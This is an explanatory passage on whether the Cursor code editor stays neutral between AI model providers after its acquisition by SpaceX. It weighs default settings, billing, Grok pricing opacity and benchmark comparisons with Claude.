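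IDC describes Codex and Claude Code as tightly coupled to their makers' models. Each maker can train its model and design its agent together, which may improve results and lower costs. Cursor lets developers choose a different model for each task, but this makes it dependent on its suppliers' prices and decisions. SpaceXSI is trying to get the benefits of tight coupling with Grok while still offering other companies' models.

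Cursor still gives developers more freedom to choose models than Codex or Claude Code, but it favours its owner's models more strongly than Copilot does or than its own earlier plans did. How developers see the change depends a good deal on whether they regard Cursor as a SpaceXSI product or as a way to use models from any company.

### Is Cursor still neutral?

Cursor has publicly promised less neutrality between model providers than some customers may have assumed. When the companies announced the acquisition in June, chief executive Michael Truell wrote that he was excited to join SpaceX "to build useful AI", according to The National (2026). In its statement on completing the deal, Cursor promised "more capable models at lower cost" and described the editor as one place where SpaceX's intelligence would become useful, but didn't mention other companies' models.

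In October, SpaceXSI said that third-party models were "still available", and it kept them when it renamed the editor in November. Neither the statement nor the decision to keep them commits SpaceXSI to giving rivals' models the same price, prominence or place in the subscription as Grok.

Critics think an editor can influence which models people choose even if it still offers every model. Kilo's *Congratulations to the Cursor team!* quotes the research firm Gartner as saying that control of the harness "steers demand toward preferred models". Kilo sells a competing coding tool and advises companies to keep their choice of models open, so it benefits from this argument. But Cursor's default settings, hidden routing and team surcharge fit Gartner's description, as does the new name, which puts Grok's brand on the whole editor.

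There is also a substantial case that SpaceXSI does not plan to hide better alternatives from Cursor's customers. Premium subscribers can choose Claude, Gemini and many other models at the makers' own prices, or connect their own keys. In November, Cursor's documentation still recommended GPT and Claude models for complex tasks, which would be unlikely if the company were determined to hide them.

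Separate billing can also be fairer. When a fee includes an allowance for expensive models, people who rarely use them help pay for those who use them constantly. Under the new plan, someone who uses only Grok doesn't subsidise a colleague's use of Claude. Claude users can see what each request costs and decide whether the result is worth it.

The new plan shows subscribers Claude's price but mostly hides Grok's. They can't make the same comparison with Grok because SpaceXSI shows included usage as a share of a pool whose size it doesn't publish. On a newer version of Cursor's own benchmark, Grok 4.7 cost $10.19 per task at its highest setting. A subscriber with usage left in the pool would see the percentage fall but wouldn't pay any of that sum separately.

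Developers can pay less than the list price for Claude through Anthropic's own subscriptions, which offer far more usage for the money. This weakens the accusation that SpaceXSI alone is distorting the market, because Anthropic also makes Claude cheapest in its own product.

Cursor's recommendations would be a better test of its neutrality than the number of models it lists. On CursorBench 4.0, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Grok 4.7 and cost about a third less per task at the settings Schmalbach compared. A neutral code editor would have good reason to recommend Opus for difficult work in new chats, even though SpaceXSI would prefer that developers use Grok.
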